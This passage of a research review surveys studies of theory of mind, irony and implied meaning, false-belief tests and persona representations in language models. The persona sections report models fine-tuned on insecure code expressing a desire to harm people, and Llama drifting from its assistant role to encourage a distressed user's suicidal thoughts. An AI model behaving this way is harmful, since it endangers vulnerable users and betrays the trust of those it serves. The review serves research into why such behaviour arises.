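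The design probably makes the gap look larger than it is. The main character is unaware of the crucial fact in every story, so a model could score 100% on the question about knowledge by always answering "no". Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, may be doing this, since it gets 91.8% on that question but does far worse than chance at predicting behaviour. Adding stories in which Mary has looked inside the can would show how much the high scores depend on real inference.

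Gu and colleagues also tried reminding models of their own answer about what the character knew. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to 96.9% at predicting the character's behaviour, and from 24.9% to 84.1% at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o improved from 49.5% to 82.8% at predicting behaviour but reached only 42.2% at judging whether it was reasonable. A general instruction to keep everyone's mental state in mind made little difference.

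In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) asked whether models lack the ability to apply what they infer or have it but don't use it. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on what characters know but 28.9% on what they will do. With a reminder, its score on behaviour rose to 63.2%. A solved example from the same kind of scenario raised it to 66.0%, but the model's score on reasonableness fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. That looks more like a change in which answers the model prefers than a recovered ability. The researchers say that such an improvement doesn't prove the model already had the knowledge.

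The baseline figures also vary between studies. Gu and colleagues had reported 54.6% for the same Llama model on reasonableness, about twice what Saxena and colleagues found, so details such as the prompt or the scoring method must affect the results a good deal.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on what they infer, whereas *SimpleToM* concerns what a character will do. Several agents, all controlled by the same model, share a simulated house. Each can enter only some of the rooms and send a limited number of messages, so the agents must work out what their partners need to know. On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models completed any task on all three of its attempts, but on average they correctly answered 45.0% of questions about a partner's knowledge.

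These two figures are measured differently, since the first requires three successes in a row. By that standard, Gemini-Pro's success rate on the knowledge questions falls from 63.3% to 37.5%. The harder tasks were also modelled mostly on ones that leading models had failed to complete, which would widen any gap between knowing and doing. On the easier half, Gemini-Pro did better on the tasks than on the questions, completing 39.2% of the tasks and answering 27.5% of the questions correctly.

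*Position* (2024) likewise reports a model that acted on its partner's likely behaviour better than it could predict that behaviour when asked, and concludes that neither ability implies the other. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) reports a similar split between judging language and producing it. Models that correctly judged whether a remark suited its context were generally no more likely to produce a suitable one for the same item.

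All of these studies compare one kind of output with another. Asking a model whether Mary knows about the mould may prompt an inference it wouldn't otherwise make. If the model wrongly predicts what she will do, it may have inferred her ignorance and not used it, or it may have made no inference about what she knew. A reminder would help in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers could train a probe on stories in which some characters know the crucial fact and others don't, then apply it while the model answers only the question about behaviour. If the hidden states encoded Mary's ignorance and the model still predicted that she would report the mould, *SimpleToM* would show the same kind of gap as the birdhouse example.

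## Implied meaning, irony and the beliefs behind an utterance

To predict what Mary will do with the mouldy crisps, a model has to work out what she knows. Listeners make similar inferences whenever a speaker means something other than what the words say. In an example from Ma and colleagues, Ann asks, "Do you sell paste?" and Bill replies, "I sell rubber cement." Ann will conclude that he doesn't sell paste, because he would have said yes if he did. A model could reach the same conclusion by a shortcut, if it had learned that shopkeepers who name a different product usually mean no. The shortcut would fail if Ann asked, "Do you sell glue?", because rubber cement is a glue and the same reply would mean yes.

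Indirect requests can mislead a model in similar ways. "Can you open the window?" is literally a question about ability, but in a stuffy room it is a request, and a guest who says "yes" without opening the window has misunderstood it. Because "can you" is such a common way to make a request, a model might also misread the question as a request when a physiotherapist is asking whether a patient with a healing shoulder is able to open a window.

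*(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) uses an example of irony from an older test. A teacher says of a new pupil who did badly in her entrance examination, "This one is really sharp." Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, gave a 99% probability to the literal reading, that the pupil is smart. A model that relied on stock phrases would make the opposite mistake with "Oh, brilliant, just what I needed". The wording is typical of sarcasm, but a man locked out of his house might say it sincerely to a neighbour who has brought the spare key.

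Models sometimes label remarks as sarcastic when they aren't. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a sitcom scene in which Raj doubts Howard's story about a dog walk and calls him a "big liar". Annotators labelled the line as not sarcastic, but all five models called it sarcasm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 91% of non-sarcastic lines when it reasoned step by step, but only 66% when the researchers had it compare the emotion of each remark with the emotion of its context.

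### One question in many scenes

Any of these phrases may have appeared thousands of times in a model's training text, so the model could answer correctly by imitating that text. Researchers try to rule this out by putting the same words in different scenes, altering stories that models have probably seen, or writing new ones. In DRInQ, a test of what people imply by asking questions, Arai and Ren kept each question's wording the same and varied the scene.

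The test began with 30 everyday questions chosen by hand, which GPT-4o expanded to 300. Given a question and an intent, such as scolding or offering, GPT-4o then wrote a scene in which someone asks the question with that intent, and the comment the speaker is implying. A model taking the test reads the question and one scene, then picks the implied comment from five options. One of the wrong options is the question's default meaning, and the others come from different scenes for the same question.

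In one item, a timid guest asks a host who is sitting by an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The right answer is "Please close the window." The wrong answers include advice to put on a jacket and an offer to turn on the heater, either of which would fit the question in a different scene.

Arai and Ren also gave the items to people, and kept the 819 on which at least four out of five annotators agreed. On a difficult subset of 400, OpenAI's o3 did best with 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65%. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both scored 62%, and the smallest model, GPT-5-nano, scored 45%. Guessing would score 20%, and the annotators averaged 88%. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier.

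The gap between models and people is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Arai and Ren chose the difficult items partly because annotators disagreed with a model or with GPT-4o's original intended answer. The annotators' consensus matched that intended answer on only 27% of the difficult items, compared with 94% of the rest. A model that interprets scenes as GPT-4o does will therefore score badly on the difficult items because of how they were chosen. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%. The selection also favours people. Because at least four out of five annotators agreed on every item, their average agreement with the consensus couldn't fall below 80%, however hard the items were.

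Models may also be able to answer some items without considering the question. The scene with the guest mentions a window, and "Please close the window" is the only answer that mentions one. GPT-4o wrote each right answer for its own scene and most of the wrong ones for other scenes, so models could often find the right answer by matching topics. Arai and Ren don't report how often models still choose the right answer when the question is removed, which would test this.

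Models can also read too much into a single adverb or facial expression, unlike Mistral, which read too little into the teacher's remark. In one scene, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" Annotators took this as an offer of help. A model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because it interpreted the confidence as condescension. In another scene, a parent looks sheepish while asking a child to turn the volume down, and a model interpreted the request as an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

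Arai and Ren also tried prompts that warned against unsupported hostile readings or told models to consider the literal question, the scene and the speaker's intent in turn. The prompts raised GPT-5-nano's score on the full set from 41% to 73% and GPT-5-mini's from 71% to 81%, but hardly affected larger models. GPT-5-nano could evidently make many of these inferences but didn't by default. Part of the improvement may come from the warnings, since Arai and Ren wrote them to counter mistakes they had already seen.

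### Scores since 2023

This work builds on earlier tests of implied meaning. Ruis and colleagues (2023) studied implicature and argued that a model's success depends on how its developers fine-tune it. Hu and colleagues (2023) compared models with people on a range of implied meanings and found that models often misread irony and humour. According to *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), such studies generally found that large models could score highly and made some of the same errors as people.

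By 2025, the leading models had come close to human scores on some of these tests, while smaller ones still often took remarks literally, as *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports. *On the Same Wavelength?* used a game in which a speaker sees a number on a scale and gives a clue so that others can guess it. For 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), the clue was "early winter", and people guessed 76 on average. The largest models guessed almost as accurately as people, and the guesses of the best model in each family had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. But people's guesses varied more than the models' did.

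de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave newer models short stories that psychologists use to test understanding of lies, jokes and sarcasm. GPT-5 explained every one correctly. A Claude model and Grok-3-mini both slipped on a story in which a boy is cleaning the kitchen and a packet of flour bursts. His father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Both models considered sarcasm, then decided that the father hadn't noticed the mess. Claude made this mistake only when it reasoned before answering.

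### Irony as an inference about the speaker

The two models' answers at least addressed the right question, whether the father had seen the flour, since his remark would be sincere if he hadn't. The rational speech act (RSA) framework turns this kind of reasoning into a calculation. It models a listener as considering what a speaker would have said to convey each possible meaning.

Suppose you ask a friend whether he has read your chapters, and he says, "I read some of them." He has read either all of them or only some, and you consider these equally likely. A literal listener *L*₀ keeps every meaning *m* of which the utterance *u* is true. A speaker *S*₁ chooses words according to how well they would lead that listener to the intended meaning. A pragmatic listener *L*₁ then works backwards from the speaker's choice:

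P_L0(m | u) ∝ [u is true of m] × P(m)

P_S1(u | m) ∝ P_L0(m | u)

P_L1(m | u) ∝ P_S1(u | m) × P(m)

"Some" is literally true in both cases, so a literal listener who hears it gives each case a probability of 1/2, while "all" makes that listener certain that the friend had read everything. A friend who had read everything would say "all" with probability 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 and "some" with probability 1/3. A friend who hadn't finished could only say "some". If you hear "some", the probability that he hadn't finished is therefore 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

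This version can't produce irony. If someone says "The weather is amazing" during a blizzard, the literal listener gives zero probability to "terrible", so no speaker who meant "terrible" would say it. Earlier researchers solved this by having the listener also infer what feeling the speaker wants to express, such as annoyance. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues instead have the listener infer the speaker's strategy *r*, which might be literal or ironic, given the context *c*:

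P(m | c, u) = Σ_r P(m | c, u, r) × P(r | c, u)

For a small example, suppose that the speaker thinks the weather is either amazing or terrible. Suppose also that people speak ironically one time in five, whatever they think of the weather, and that irony means saying the opposite of what they think. The listener compares the chance that the speaker is pleased and sincere with the chance that the speaker is displeased and ironic:

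| Who says "The weather is amazing" | Chance of being pleased with the weather | Pleased and sincere | Displeased and ironic | Probability of irony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commuter in a blizzard | 0.02 | 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 | 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.196 | 92% |
| A commuter in sunshine | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 3% |
| A skier in a blizzard | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 20% |

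The words are the same in every row, and the two blizzard rows differ only in who is speaking. To match this listener, a model has to combine the scene with what the speaker wants, as in the example of Rosa and the rain.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues applied the idea to Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 25 scenes with an ironic speaker and 25 with a sincere one. When they asked Mistral directly what each speaker meant, it gave the right reading an average probability of 0.48 in the ironic scenes and 0.95 in the sincere ones. They then had it judge whether the remark was ironic before interpreting it. The probability of the right reading rose above 0.8 in the ironic scenes but fell to 0.77 in the sincere ones, because Mistral gave an average probability of only 0.55 that a sincere speaker was being literal.

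The rest of the RSA calculation contributed little. Once Mistral had decided on the strategy, it did as well by interpreting the remark directly as it did when the researchers also calculated what else the speaker might have said. *On the Same Wavelength?* similarly found that RSA helped models choose clues but did little to help them understand clues. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026), a program that checked which of Grice's conversational principles the speaker had flouted chose the right meaning more often than competing methods. With some language models, though, it predicted people's answers no better than simpler versions did. RSA describes what a listener should infer, and a language model could give the same answers without performing the calculation.

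### Stories about false beliefs

The story about Noor's oat milk follows a format that psychologists use to test children. In the best-known version, Sally puts a toy on the bed and leaves, and Anne hides it under the bed. The correct prediction is that Sally will look on the bed when she returns. Kosinski suggested in 2023 that theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, may have emerged spontaneously in language models. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks so that models couldn't rely on memory. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

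Newly written stories can still follow a familiar template. In one common task, a character finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and wrongly believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. He gave many examples of changes like this where GPT-3.5 passed the original task but failed the altered one. A model that had only learned that characters in these stories believe labels would make the same mistake.

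Researchers have since used programs to generate stories that models are very unlikely to have seen. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) uses stories in which characters move between rooms, with questions such as "Where does Bob think Alice is?" GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 100% on the Sally–Anne story, but 75% and 87% respectively on generated stories with the same number of events. The new stories also have a less familiar form, so we can't attribute the whole drop to memorisation. Twelve students averaged 96% on the generated stories.

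In a harder version, the models read a story of 100 events and had to say where one character thinks a second character thinks a third is. GPT-5.4, released in 2026, scored only nine points higher than GPT-4. All the models did much better when Getachew and Saparov asked for the same location without mentioning anyone's thoughts, so the models' errors didn't come only from failing to track the story. But the reworded question also indicated which event to look for.

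Some failures depend heavily on how researchers choose the stories. Sahin and colleagues cite a study by Sclar and colleagues in which accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Sclar's team had searched for stories that would cause mistakes, so these figures don't measure how often models fail on typical stories.

### Base models and the word "thinks"

Most of these results come from post-trained models. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models, including many base models, on passages written for an earlier study. In each passage, one character moves another's belongings, and the owner either sees this or doesn't. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "box" and "basket". This test suits base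 models because continuing a sentence doesn't require following instructions.

The 192 passages varied what the owner saw, which location came first and which came last, so always choosing the most recent location wouldn't work. In 14 of the 41 models, the owner's knowledge clearly affected the probabilities, always in the right direction. The best accuracy was 74.5%, reached by both the base and post-trained versions of OLMo-2-13B, while people scored 82.7%. Larger models generally did better, but post-training made no clear difference. Pretraining alone can therefore give a model some sensitivity to what a character knows, although average accuracy across all 41 models was only 56.4%.

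Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". Writers often use "thinks" when somebody may be wrong, so the word itself is a surface cue that the belief is false. The verb's effect in people was within the range found in models, so people could have learned this cue from language alone. But the owner's knowledge had a much larger effect on people than on any of the models.

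### Does reasoning make models robust?

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. De Haan and colleagues tested whether this helps with altered stories. They wrote new versions of Ullman's changes in case his had entered the training data. Claude earned 10 of 14 points with reasoning on and 7 with it off. This is weak evidence, because the test had only 14 questions about seven stories and gave half points for partly right answers.

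In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer, noting that Jake had packed the box. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models find answers they were already capable of, but doesn't give them a new kind of understanding. Being asked why may also have hinted that the first answer was wrong.

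No model fully solved either of two stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is out, Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Since nothing hides the flower, Adu should see it when he comes back. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and said Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think that solving the story requires picturing the scene. Yet the same models did well on a story about a see-through shoe box, which also depends on what someone can see. That story states that the contents are visible, whereas readers of the flower story have to infer this, and its plot closely follows the Sally–Anne story. The right answer is also debatable, because the flower story says Adu doesn't know what happened and doesn't make clear whether the question is about the moment before or after he looks around.

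A more serious problem appears in results by Kim and colleagues that de Haan and colleagues reproduce. The questions come from a reworded set of Sally–Anne stories, in some of which the character has a true belief:

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

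On false beliefs alone, o1-preview looks perfect and GPT-4o poor. But o1-preview seems biased toward answering that characters are mistaken, even when they aren't. If the stories came in matched pairs, o1-preview would have got both stories right in 36% of pairs, and GPT-4o in somewhere between 19% and 38.5%. So o1-preview's large advantage on false beliefs could come mostly from a different default answer.

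### Do beliefs and implied meanings share machinery?

If understanding an implied meaning involves working out what the speaker believes and wants, the same parts of a model might do both. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) first compared 48 models' scores on tests of theory of mind and pragmatics, and found a correlation of 0.68. Larger models tend to do better at everything, which could produce such a correlation, but theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than two tests of general language ability did.

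They then borrowed a method neuroscientists use to locate brain regions. In 20 models, they compared hidden states on stories that require reasoning about minds with hidden states on controls. For example, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros in a game, but a glitch changes the offer to one euro, and Ben rejects it. One version asks what Ben believes about Nora, and the control asks how much money he ends up with. The story is the same in both, so any differences must come from the question. They set to zero the units (single numbers in the hidden states) that differed most between the two conditions, up to 1% of each model's units.

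Removing the selected units lowered scores by 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatics, on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of units from those that had responded least to the difference between the stories. Removing the selected units lowered scores by only 0.06 and 0.07 more than this, so roughly three-quarters of the loss also occurred in the control. If the scale is log-odds, as is usual for such statistical models, a difference of 0.06 is about one and a half percentage points for a language model that scores around 50%.

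The effect also wasn't clearly specific to social reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues predicted that pragmatics would suffer more than general language ability, but the difference was too uncertain to confirm this. In further tests, removing the selected units harmed object tracking about as much as performance on the social tasks. Most of the evidence came from units selected with stories about beliefs and economic games. Units selected with stories about irony and deceit, which should matter most for pragmatics, didn't have the predicted effect.

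Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. It fits with Sahin and colleagues' finding that the same attention heads handle outdated beliefs and outdated photographs. Steering those heads with a direction from photograph stories changed a model's answers about beliefs slightly more than using a direction from belief stories. Theory of mind and pragmatics may therefore share a general ability to track both how things are and how someone or something represents them.

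### What a pass and a failure show

A correct answer to a single item is weak evidence, because a model might reach it through a literal reading, a stock phrase or a remembered plot. The evidence is stronger if the answer changes whenever a relevant fact does, as with paste and glue, and stays the same when only the style changes. Giving credit only when both matched versions are answered correctly would remove much of the benefit of always giving the same answer.

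A model that passed even this test might be following a rule, such as "people expect things to be where they last saw them." But that rule is a large part of understanding belief, and people probably use it too. A model that understood more would also handle cases where the rule doesn't apply, such as when the flower is in plain view.

Failures can also have several causes. As Kwon's birdhouse messages showed, a model can represent what a speaker wants and still respond badly. On Getachew and Saparov's stories, DeepSeek-R1 often ran out of space before it reached an answer, and GPT-4 often replied that it didn't have enough information, so in those cases neither model named the wrong location. In DRInQ, a wrong answer may only mean that a model reads more into an adverb than most annotators do.

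Looking inside the model could help separate these causes. In Sahin and colleagues' study, the heads that signal an outdated belief are in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and later heads retrieve a location from the story. When the researchers removed this signal from the hidden state during false-belief stories, the later heads attended more to the object's current location than to its old one. Researchers could look for the same signal while the model processes the story about Adu. If the signal marked his belief as outdated after he came back into the room, the error would be in how the model represents what he can see. If it didn't, and the model still answered "the chest", the error would have arisen later, when the model selected its answer.

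## Persona and social role

In the story about the flower, Adu's false belief should last only until he looks at the suitcase. His persona, including whether he admits his mistakes, can last for years. His social role, such as being somebody's manager, can also last for years, but it changes with the person he is talking to.

Researchers define "persona" in two ways. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines it as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across the documents one speaker produces. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) treats it as a behavioural disposition of the model, specified by a short description and a rubric for scoring how strongly a response shows it. The second paper acknowledges that the term has no precise definition.

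The rubric makes measurement easy because a judge can score a single reply. But the four personas in that study are "evil", "sycophantic", "impolite" and "humorous", and under the speaker-based definition each is at most one trait of a persona. "Impolite" is hardly more than a tone, because a kind person can write a rude reply on a bad day.

A model can keep a character's accent and vocabulary consistent without keeping the character consistent. Suppose a model plays a sea captain who says "aye" and "ye scurvy dogs" in every reply. In one scene, he turns the ship around to rescue a cabin boy. In the next, he abandons another boy to save an hour, and nothing in the story explains the change. Both scenes would get full marks on a rubric for pirate speech, but the first would not help a reader predict the second.

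Minder and colleagues point out that someone may write formally at work and casually with friends while keeping a single persona, because the person still responds to each kind of situation in the same way. A bookkeeper might write "I regret to report an error in the March figures" to her manager and "I totally botched your tax form" to her sister. She admits a mistake in both messages, though they share almost no words. A good test of persona therefore changes the topic and wording and checks whether the conduct stays the same.

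### Simulators, role play and persona selection

There are three main accounts of what a model does when it takes on a role. The simulator view comes from the writer janus, and *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) adopts much of it. It distinguishes the model, or "simulator", from the characters in its text, or "simulacra", much as one might distinguish the laws of physics from the things that obey them. On this view, only the simulacra can have goals. The model will continue a story about a villain as readily as one about a hero, and either character may fail if that is how such stories usually go.

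Shanahan and colleagues add the idea of role play. A chatbot's prompt describes a character, and the model continues the text as that character probably would. The model is more like an improviser than an actor with a rehearsed part, because it keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far.

Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character is unsettled, and they illustrate this with a guessing game. The chatbot "thinks of" an object and a person asks yes-or-no questions about it. When the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, whereas someone who had really chosen an object would name the same one each time. In the researchers' view, a chatbot has no "true authentic voice", so a user who coaxes it into making threats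 has not exposed its true self. They take no position on whether the characters are explicitly represented inside the model, and their discussion mainly concerns base models.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend these ideas to post-training. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the formal version of *the persona selection model*, each training example counts as evidence about who the Assistant is. If the example pairs an input *x* with a response *y*, then

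p(persona | x, y) ∝ p(y | x, persona) × p(persona)

Suppose a model initially gives a 98% probability that the Assistant is careful and a 2% probability that it is malicious. A careful Assistant adds a security flaw to code unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so half the time. After one training example with such a flaw, the odds of careful to malicious are 0.98 × 0.01 to 0.02 × 0.5, or about even. After two, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is 98%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of Assistant would probably have written it, so the example would barely change the odds.

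Marks and colleagues cite a similar pattern in real fine-tuning experiments. Models trained to write insecure code also began to generate text expressing a desire to harm people. This effect mostly disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names also generated text stating that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

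In all three accounts, a base model can produce many characters, and context narrows the range. The accounts differ mainly in what they predict. The simulator view predicts that the model itself will not favour any character's interests. The role-play account predicts that a conversation can gradually replace the character the developers intended. Persona selection predicts that if training makes one kind of act more likely, it should also make other acts typical of the same sort of person more likely.

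One result counts against a strict simulator view of post-trained models, because a neutral simulator of a fair coin would not prefer either side. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. On heads, Claude would get a harmless probability problem, and on tails it would have to help poison a city's water supply. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

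Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, or that the model itself may have acquired preferences. They leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. They also attribute odd mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word, to the model's limited ability to simulate the Assistant. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes their account hard to refute with examples of behaviour that doesn't seem human.

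### How researchers extract a persona vector

If models represent personas, researchers should be able to find traits in their hidden states. A persona vector is a direction in those states that corresponds to one trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took an existing method for finding these vectors and adapted it to base models, which don't reliably follow instructions such as "be evil". They described a character in the third person ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and had the model continue a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. A second description gave Alex the opposite trait.

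They used 20 situations and five versions of each description, which gave 100 continuations per persona. A judge model scored each continuation for the trait and for coherence, and they discarded those that scored too low on either. The persona vector is the difference between the two sets' average hidden states over the tokens the model generated.

They steered the model by adding this vector at one layer, scaled to a fixed fraction of the typical length of a hidden state there. They measured its effect on 20 neutral prompts that they had not used to extract the vector.

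The new prompts matter because the two sets of continuations differ in both vocabulary and conduct. An evil Alex takes cash and a good Alex returns it, so the vector could largely represent talk of theft. If it also makes the model behave worse in unrelated situations, it must capture something more general. Even so, the judge rates only text, so cruel-sounding language may raise the evil score. The evidence is relevant to pretraining because Moskvoretskii and colleagues found vectors that work in base models from early in training.

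Failing to extract a persona vector for a trait is weak evidence that a model lacks the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used persona vectors to audit two open models and found that some traits appeared by default, others appeared only with steering, and some could not be extracted at all. But a vector from a related fine-tuned model could sometimes induce a trait that the standard method had failed to find.

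### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had three post-trained models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 answers. A judge model removed answers that didn't fit the role. The researchers then averaged the hidden states from the remaining answers to get one or two vectors per role, depending on how fully the model had played the role.

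The direction along which these vectors varied most had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and hermits at the other. The roles were arranged very similarly along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' default answers, given without any role, lay close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average hidden state for default answers minus the average for answers in which the model fully played a role.

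Steering the models along the axis affects which character they adopt. When asked to play an economist and say where it came from, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After Lu and colleagues steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose, especially in Llama and Gemma.

To find out what the axis represents before post-training, they took it from post-trained models and added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", which don't mention an assistant or an AI. With steering towards the Assistant, the speakers in the completions were more often therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often people with a religious or spiritual purpose. They also called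 themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often. In Gemma they became less outgoing and less anxious, and in Llama less creative and less curious.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly builds on helpful human characters that the base model already represents, and that associations such as being an AI come later. The changes form a recognisable type of person, which we would not expect if the direction only made a few polite words more likely. But professionals and mystics also write in different genres, so the changes may partly reflect genre. The completions are self-descriptions, so they can't show whether the speaker would act like a helpful professional when given a problem.

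Lu and colleagues also ran the post-trained Gemma's role-play answers through its base model and found nearly identical main directions. This result is weaker because both models processed the same text. If the bard's answers often mention moonlight and the reviewer's often mention criteria, two models with similar knowledge of words could arrange the answers similarly without representing either character.

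The list of roles mixes social roles such as "teacher" with kinds of being such as "ghost" and terms such as "narcissist" that are closer to personas. Along the main direction, a teacher differs from a ghost in manner and subject as well as in relation to the listener. A test of social role would have to change only that relation, as in Searle's example of the general and the private. A model should assign high probability to an immediate "Yes, sir" when the general says "Could somebody clean up this room?", and perhaps to a surprised reaction when the private says it.

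### What a model infers about its user

A model might also represent the person it is talking to. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes to read attributes such as a user's age, gender and education from a chatbot's hidden states, and displayed the results beside the conversation. One version let users correct how the chatbot represented them. In a user study, the probes became steadily more accurate for men as the chat went on but improved comparatively little for women. The chat histories showed that the probes often got women's gender and education wrong.

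People rarely state their education when they ask for help with a holiday, so a correct reading might seem to require an inference about the person. But vocabulary and spelling also give clues. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues that a probe's score means little until we know how well simple features of the text predict the same thing (the floor) and how well the full text could predict it (the ceiling). The useful figure is the share of the gap between them that the probe recovers:

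share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a probe scores 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.90, the probe recovers 63% of the gap between wording alone and the ceiling when wording alone scores 0.10, but only 14% when wording alone scores 0.55. Garg reanalysed the dashboard study and found that wording alone predicted age, gender, education and socioeconomic status about as well as the probes did.

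The chatbot may still use that wording to build a representation of its user that affects its answers, but only experiments that change the chatbot's hidden states can provide evidence of this.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what three post-trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters take their user to be, which may differ from who the user is. They measured this by having each model read a conversation and then answer multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user. Next, they had one copy of the model read the conversation, and a small component compressed its hidden state into 128 numbers. A second component wrote those numbers into another copy, which saw only the question. They trained the two components until the second copy gave the same answers as a model that had read both the conversation and the question.

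In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the 128 numbers to steer from one value of an attribute to another, such as from male to female, changed 78% of answers. Steering the ordinary hidden state changed 21%, and random directions changed 13%. In Qwen3-8B, random directions changed 27% of answers, and the learned directions changed about twice as many. In Llama, the edits also changed 37% of answers about attributes that were supposed to stay the same, perhaps partly because some attributes, such as education and income, are associated.

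When Holmov and colleagues edited the user's apparent intent but kept a harmful request identical, the edits also changed whether the models refused. The wording of the request can't explain that difference. The result is consistent with the idea that a model's reply depends partly on who seems to be asking, although an edit that acted directly on refusal could have the same effect.

Their study also shows that artificial cues can mislead. Probes trained on prompts that stated the user's attributes scored 0.98–0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.66–0.72 on new ones. The first probes had apparently learned to recognise the statements, much as an emotion probe might learn to recognise the word "devastated".

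### Whether a role holds

Consistency is a useful test because a persona should still predict behaviour after the topic changes. Lu and colleagues tested this in conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and measured where the replies fell on the Assistant Axis. The models stayed near their usual position when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

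Drift seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on gradual buildup, so a long conversation may drift mainly because the messages in it change. A summary of the latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Requests for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation kept the model near the Assistant end. Messages that disclosed emotional distress, asked for a particular literary voice or pressed the model to describe its own experience moved it away.

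Position on the axis can also change without a change in character. The measurement averages hidden states over the whole reply, and a reply to someone in distress will differ in subject and tone from a reply about code even if the speaker's values are unchanged. A good doctor also sounds different at a bedside and in a meeting. By Minder and colleagues' definition, that is a single persona responding to two situations.

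Models that drift from the Assistant persona can also behave more harmfully. Lu and colleagues had models play a role in one turn, then sent a harmful request in the next. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39–0.52. Distance alone doesn't determine what a character will do, since demons gave more harmful replies than angels at about the same distance. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama gradually moved away from the Assistant end and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

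To prevent this, Lu and colleagues limited how far the hidden state could move. If **v** is the Assistant Axis, with length 1, and τ is the lowest value they allow, the new state is

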